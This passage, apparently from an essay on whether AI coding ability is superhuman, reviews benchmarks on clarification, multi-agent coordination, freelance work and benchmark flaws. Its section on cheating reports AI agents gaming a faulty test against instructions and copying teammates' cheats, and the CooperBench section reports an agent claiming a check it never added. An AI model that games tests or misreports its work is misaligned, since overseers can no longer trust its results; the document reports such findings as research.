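Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had similar scores on the ordinary version of SWE-bench, but with the strongest instructions Sonnet 4 asked in 82% of the cases where it should have, and Qwen never asked. A model's skill at fixing well-described bugs is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice that a description is incomplete. If even a benchmark built from real projects doesn't predict this well, a contest score is unlikely to do better. The experiment may understate how often some models ask, because it counted only questions in the first three turns and would have missed any from a model that read the code for longer first.

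In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. All six solved significantly more tasks than when they had only the summary and could not ask. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, while Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. So the best model could use the answers well, and its larger problem was failing to ask for them.

The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know. Haiku asked three questions on every task. Qwen asked roughly six and got the most information, but when the user told it which files to change, it still searched the code for them.

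These models are old; Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. The simulated user was also easier to deal with than the clinic manager would be, because it had a complete description of the problem and its requirements never changed. But the summaries left out more than real vague reports usually do, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to notice.

*LHAW* (2026) looks at longer tasks and distinguishes several ways an agent can fail to clarify. The agent may start critical work before asking, ask too few questions for the amount of missing information, or make an assumption and carry on without checking it. The clinic's engineer would make the last mistake by assuming that each phone number belongs to only one patient. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success, and uses the results to train models to ask about the kinds that matter most.

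*AM-Bench* (October 2026) estimates how much agents would improve if they received the information they asked for. Clarification would raise the success rate by an estimated 15.3 percentage points when a task's goal was incomplete or ambiguous, and by 8.1 points when context was missing or ambiguous. It mostly helped agents finish more of the work, and did much less to stop them from violating a task's constraints. The estimates come from matched runs with full information, so a real user who gave poor answers would help less. But they suggest that unclear goals were still lowering agents' success rates considerably in autumn 2026, after AI had beaten everyone at AtCoder.

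### Two agents on one codebase

Engineers also have to fit their work together with other people's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested AI agents on this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that usually require changes to the same or closely related code. In one condition, a single agent added both features. In the other, two agents each received one feature and a separate copy of the code. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's changes. The benchmark then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

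Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. Across all the models, including weaker ones, the average drop from one agent to two was 30%. The standard of success was the same, since the lone agent also had to get both features right. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

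The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. This reduced conflicts in which both had edited the same lines, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. According to Khatua and colleagues, this is because the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

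The researchers read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent had been clear about its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

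There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Khatua and colleagues did not test pairs of people under the same conditions, and people might also do badly if they couldn't look at each other's code. Real teams use shared branches and reviews so they don't have to trust a colleague's description of the code. The models tested date from late 2025, and later ones may coordinate better.

A more basic objection is that a company could give both features to one agent. Companies form teams of engineers partly because one person can't do all the work in time or know all the code. If a single agent can do the work of several people, the company needs less coordination, and being bad at it matters less. This objection is strong for two small features but weaker for a project so large that many agents must work at once. It doesn't apply when the other party is a person, such as an engineer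 on another team who is changing the same system.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which correct code would fail one of the visible tests because that test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

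The description specifies one thing and the test requires another, which is a small example of an unclear requirement. The useful response is to tell somebody about the mismatch.

Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating continued even when a reviewer rejected the cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats. Of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected".

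Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

A test of one agent working alone would have missed most of this. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents also cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

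Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages don't measure how often teams of agents cheat in companies. They do show that a model's behaviour when it works alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. The contest results couldn't have revealed this problem, because they came from a single developer's system working towards a score that the contest judge computed correctly.

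### Freelance projects

Tests based on paid work are less artificial in some ways than these experiments. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The collection includes each project's written brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

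Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI passes. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, partly because most of the AI work had obvious faults, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the faults became harder to spot.

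The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. It tended to succeed on cheap projects, so those it completed made up only about 1.2% of the total price. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large improvement in 13 months on whole jobs rather than short exercises, and it makes the 2.5% score badly out of date as evidence of what AI can't do.

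The index covers much more than software, though. Its 23 categories include video, 3D modelling, architecture, product design and music. Web and game development are mostly programming, and data analysis sometimes is, but the researchers left out back-end, desktop and mobile development and the testing of clients' websites. Many of these were hard to assess in the web browser the evaluators used. The index therefore omits much of what professional software engineers do.

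The scores of individual models also suggest that the Remote Labor Index measures something other than coding ability. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the index, but was less than four points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether maintainers could accept a code change. Part of the rise in index scores since 2025 may have come from models getting better at producing or checking images and video.

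The index also doesn't test what an agent does with a vague request. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed for the project, and they excluded jobs that required teamwork or talking to the client. In 2025, they told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." The brief for one project, a browser game in which objects fall into a box and merge, specifies the controls, physics, screen layout, sounds and a maximum file size of 5 MB. The freelancer who did the work supplied the brief, so it may include answers that the client gave only after the project began.

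The index is a far better test than a contest of whether AI can finish a job to a client's satisfaction. But a person finds out what the client wants before the AI sees the project.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks the real work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

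The average combines very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. GPT-5.6 was already good at speeding up individual programs for OpenAI's chips, so trouble writing fast code probably doesn't fully explain the 25%. Serving code also has to fit into a large system that many other people are changing, which may be part of the problem, though the published figures don't establish the cause.

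These rates depend on which tasks the researchers handed over. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 40%. If the researchers then trust the agents more and give them three hard tasks for every easy one, the rate falls to 30%, although the agents are no worse. Choosing easier tasks would have the opposite effect. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so we can't treat the doubling since March as a pure measure of progress.

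A failure to finish without help may also be minor. An agent that needs a one-sentence correction after three hours of good work counts as needing help, but it has saved the researcher most of those three hours. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents extremely useful even though they often need help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

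The 46% is evidence against the broad claim. If contest wins meant that AI was better than the best engineers at everything engineers do, we would expect it to finish many more of these tasks alone, since OpenAI's researchers had access to some of the best models in the world and the tasks were shorter than AtCoder's seven-hour Algorithm final. The gap could be smaller than it looks, because people also ask colleagues for help during a half-day task, and OpenAI published no rate for people working unaided.

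### How much AI speeds up experienced developers

Surveys about the value of AI should be read with some caution because developers have misjudged it before. In METR's 2025 productivity trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20%.

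The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is a historical result, but one of METR's explanations for it still matters for unclear requirements. The developers knew many unwritten things about their projects that the AI didn't, such as which kinds of change the other maintainers would accept, and people don't have that advantage in a contest.

In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither estimate ruled out zero effect. Many developers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true saving was likely to be larger and decided to change the design. Both trials measured how fast people work with AI, so even a large speedup wouldn't show that AI could do the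 work without them, including finding out what the clinic needs.

### Whether this is coding or management

Someone who believes that AI is already a superhuman coder can accept all of these results and say that they are about management. Many companies have product managers who work out what customers want and team leaders who divide up the work. A programmer can be brilliant and still need clear instructions, and an AtCoder finalist who runs meetings badly can still code.

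The reply is right about some decisions. Whether the clinic should spend its money on reminders or another receptionist is a management question, and an engineer with no opinion on it may still write excellent code. But other questions come up only when someone starts to change the program. Suppose the booking system identifies patients by phone number. If a mother and her two children share a number, a reply of "can't come" could cancel the wrong appointment. The manager doesn't know how the system stores patients, so the request couldn't have covered this. The manager may be the right person to decide what should happen, but only someone who understands the code can notice that a decision is needed. Noticing this is part of programming, and most of the models in *Ambig-SWE* did it badly.

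A company could try to settle such questions before the AI starts by writing a complete specification. That takes a page for a contest problem, but for the clinic someone would have to study the code, find the shared phone numbers and every other awkward case, and say what the program should do in each, which is much of the engineer's job.

A better defence is that AI works fast enough to skip many of the questions. An agent could build a version of the reminders in ten minutes, show it to the manager, and change whatever was wrong. People often find it easier to say what they dislike about a working program than to describe what they want in advance. For the wording and timing of the messages, this would probably work better than asking. This approach works badly when a demonstration doesn't reveal the mistake, such as cancelling a child's appointment, or when the mistake does harm before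 anyone can correct it, such as telling a patient's relative which department the patient is visiting.

How much these results matter depends on what "superhuman coding" means. If it means beating the best person at one type of task, the contest wins are enough, and handling vague requests is irrelevant. If it means doing better than the best people across a professional's whole range of tasks, it includes working out what a customer needs, even if that is called management. On that definition, these results count directly against the claim that AI was superhuman by late 2026, though the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

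Even the narrower definition from *AI 2027*, which leaves people to decide which experiments matter, requires a good deal of what the reply calls management. For a company with 100 research engineers, it requires 3,000 agents that each work at 30 times an engineer's speed. If each agent had to ask a person only one question for each day's worth of an engineer's work, the agents would together ask 90,000 questions a day. That is 900 for each engineer, who would have about 32 seconds to answer each one in an eight-hour day. The agents would therefore have to settle nearly all of these questions by themselves or with each other.

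## Whether benchmarks built from real projects are better evidence

People who distrust contest wins often recommend repository benchmarks instead, mainly because they consider them more realistic. These benchmarks usually ask a model to change a repository, which is the stored code of a software project with the history of its changes. In an early review of one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI wrote that solving isolated puzzles hardly reflects the work of engineers, who have to fix and extend large projects. But the same review pointed out that the benchmark mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

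### What nine benchmarks measure

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in their reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two of them, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports.

The researchers looked for the construct behind each benchmark, the ability it is meant to measure. They left out FrontierSWE because its introductory post gave too little information. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had an explicitly stated construct, so the researchers had to infer the other six from the tasks.

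Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, which is the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria. FrontierCode also reports a weighted score. The exception is Vibe Code Bench, where an AI agent tries out each finished web application in a browser and the score is the share of predefined workflows that succeed.

A pass rate can be a reasonable measure, and contests use something very similar, but what it measures depends on the tasks. If every task is to write a change that matches a description, a high pass rate is good evidence that a model can write such changes. Berndt and colleagues argue that it doesn't necessarily show that the model can understand requirements, design a system's architecture, review code or maintain existing systems. SWE Atlas covers a wider range of work than most benchmarks, with 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 code-restructuring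 tasks, but OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes only the questions.

An average score also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Two models could both score 50%, one by passing only the easier half of the tasks and the other by passing half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. Berndt and colleagues found information about difficulty in only two of the seven benchmarks whose task data they examined.

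The study is preliminary. One researcher extracted the constructs with help from a language model, and the team did not systematically check how the benchmarks' creators had validated their tests. Berndt and colleagues argue that broad labels such as "software engineering capability" need more evidence than a pass rate, though they don't declare any of the benchmarks invalid. The same criticism applies to the broad claim that contest wins show superhuman coding ability.

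### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in an earlier benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the older tasks, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

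The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, so correct solutions could fail. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

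The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. If nobody could fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score was 83.6%, and the best models were already close to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks contained errors. That estimate looks too low after OpenAI's audit.

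Contamination had the opposite effect of faulty tests and made models look better than they were. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its problems or solutions in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, whose code and discussions AI developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For at least some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID number.

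Contamination especially helps a model when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project being tested, had added such a setting in about version 4.1. An excellent engineer who had never seen the later version would probably have failed this task. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, although OpenAI did not show that the rise came from tasks like these.

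Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much models benefit from familiarity with the projects by disguising them. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, rewrote the parts relevant to the bug and reworded the bug report. A component called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The program behaved as before and still had the bug. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

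Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tasks newer than the models. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rates held up. The fall on the older tasks therefore seems to come mainly from the loss of familiar names and code. None of the four was a top model. The experiment also doesn't suggest that memory explains everything, since a model that scored 70% on the original tasks would still score about 56% after the largest of these drops. Knowing a popular project well also helps an engineer, but not with a company's private code.

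OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, and others required details that a model could only have guessed or remembered. If the estimate is right, a model could earn at most about 70 points from sound tasks, so roughly ten or more of the 80.3 points came from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

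### Whether newer benchmarks are better

The obvious remedy is to write new tasks and keep most of them private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by 17 engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance experts. The engineers could not use bugs that anyone had already fixed in public. Most tasks start from August or September 2026 versions of projects, and 76 of the 100 are private. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

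The grading is also more careful. The team accepts a task only if the task author's own solution gets full marks and the unchanged project gets zero. The team also checked that different valid solutions passed on 35 tasks and that attempts to cheat failed on 30. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, but this includes partial credit, so the model didn't necessarily finish two-thirds of the tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its runs.

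Public code remains a problem for other benchmarks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents rebuild whole programs from a specification, although the originals are online. Three Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, each had 24 to 30 tasks out of 186 in which more than half of their code matched the original in short sequences. Eight other models never had that much overlap. By contrast, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that when models successfully restructured code, their changes had little similarity to the original ones. The effect of contamination therefore has to be checked for each model and benchmark.

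Even with better tasks, a score depends on the harness as well as the model. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench with different harnesses, and the scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest came from Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, so even a developer's own product may not show the most its model can do.

### What live contests do better

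A live contest avoids most of these faults. The problems are new, so no model can have seen the solutions in training. The organisers publish the rules beforehand, and the judge checks only a program's output, so contestants can name their functions however they like. If a correct solution fails, strong contestants will notice within hours and have good reason to complain, whereas OpenAI took 18 months to report how many of SWE-bench Verified's tests were faulty.

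A contest also shows what elite programmers can do on the same problems at the same time. At AtCoder in 2026, for example, the AI's score could be compared directly with the finalists' scores.

These advantages last only while the problems are new. Old contest problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model's score on them can be as contaminated as its score on SWE-bench Verified. Contest scoring is also reliable partly because the problems are short and exactly specified, which makes contests very unlike an engineer's job.

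### What 50% means without a human baseline

A model's score on a repository benchmark doesn't show whether the model is superhuman unless there is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A model that completes 50% of the tasks is superhuman at those tasks if the best engineers would complete 30% under the same conditions, but far behind them if they would complete 90%.

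The score also depends on how success is defined. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a "tasteful" solve rate of 39.3%. If someone set the threshold for human ability at 50%, the model would pass on the basic rate but fail on the tasteful one.

People would not necessarily score 100% on these benchmarks. A person wrote each reference solution, but the creators build or adjust the grading so that this solution passes. Another good engineer might misread the request or, on a benchmark with faulty tests, give a function a name that the tests don't accept. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had already merged, although they judged the average change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable.

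The choice of tasks can also make the comparison misleading. Suppose a model and an engineer can each do 70 of 100 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If a benchmark's creator keeps only the 30 tasks that the model fails, the model will score 0% and the engineer about 70%, although they did equally well on the full set. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final tasks to be difficult for current models. This is a sensible way to distinguish between strong models, but it makes a low AI score poor evidence that people are better.

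Many benchmarks provide a reference solution or an estimate of working time instead of human scores. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives experts' estimates of 40 to 400 hours for each of its 20 tasks. METR's time horizons use measured human times for many tasks. These figures show how large the tasks are, but not how often the best engineers would succeed under the same conditions as the AI. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index are working professionals, but not necessarily among the best.

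*TasteVal* (2026) has a much stronger human baseline, though its tasks are in AI research and don't test work on an existing repository. *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many from leading companies and universities, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task with the same time limit, computing budget and coding agent as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline.

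Taking the best attempt raises the standard, as it does with the top human score at the IOI. If every expert had an independent 50% chance of completing a task, at least one of two would succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of twelve would almost always succeed. "Better than the experts" can therefore mean different things on two benchmarks, even if the experts are equally good.

The choice of people to compare AI with matters even more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits comparisons with people in general, but most such adults can't program, so beating them would not make a system a superhuman coder. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which is about language tests, recommends training the human participants properly and paying them enough to try hard.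 *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Contest finals meet most of these requirements without special effort, because the finalists have trained for years, want to win and have public records.

Repository benchmarks lack good human baselines partly because the tasks take people so long. Even at the lowest estimate of 40 hours per task, one engineer would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to attempt all of *SWE-Marathon*. A contest's human results come from volunteers, few of whom would enter if it took 20 weeks. Finding out how well the best people would do therefore gets harder as tests become more like large software projects.

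### How the kinds of test compare

Repository benchmarks use more realistic tasks than contests, so they are better for judging whether a model can make useful changes to existing software. They are usually worse for judging whether it does this better than the best programmers, and following the advice to ignore contests would mean losing the clearest comparisons with those programmers.

Outsiders also need to check the results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises developers for announcing scores on internal tests that nobody else can examine. For instance, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what it contained or how anyone had checked it. Ganhotra proposes that every score come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests contain and what the developer did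 about contamination. If reviewers have identified a cleaner part of the benchmark, the developer should report a score for that part too. Private tasks make full disclosure harder, but an independent auditor could inspect them without publishing them.

In the table, "paid-work trials" are tests such as the Remote Labor Index.

| | Live contests | Company tests | Repository benchmarks | Paid-work trials |
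|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | High on the day | Varies; Anthropic's test is now public | Low for old public fixes, higher for new private tasks | Uncertain; the jobs are already complete |
| Human baseline | Elite contestants on the same problems | Applicants, if the company publishes their scores | Often only a reference solution | The freelancer who did each job |
| Task realism | Low | Moderate, for part of one job | Fairly high for single changes | High, but with complete briefs and little back-end software |
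| Scoring quality | High for exactly specified problems | High for program speed, less certain elsewhere | From poor to good | Human judgment of the whole result |
| Independence | Organisers set the problems, but developers may sponsor the event or run their own entry | Low, because companies test their own models | Varies; some creators sell coding tools or expert labour | Researchers designed the index, but Anthropic reported the latest scores |
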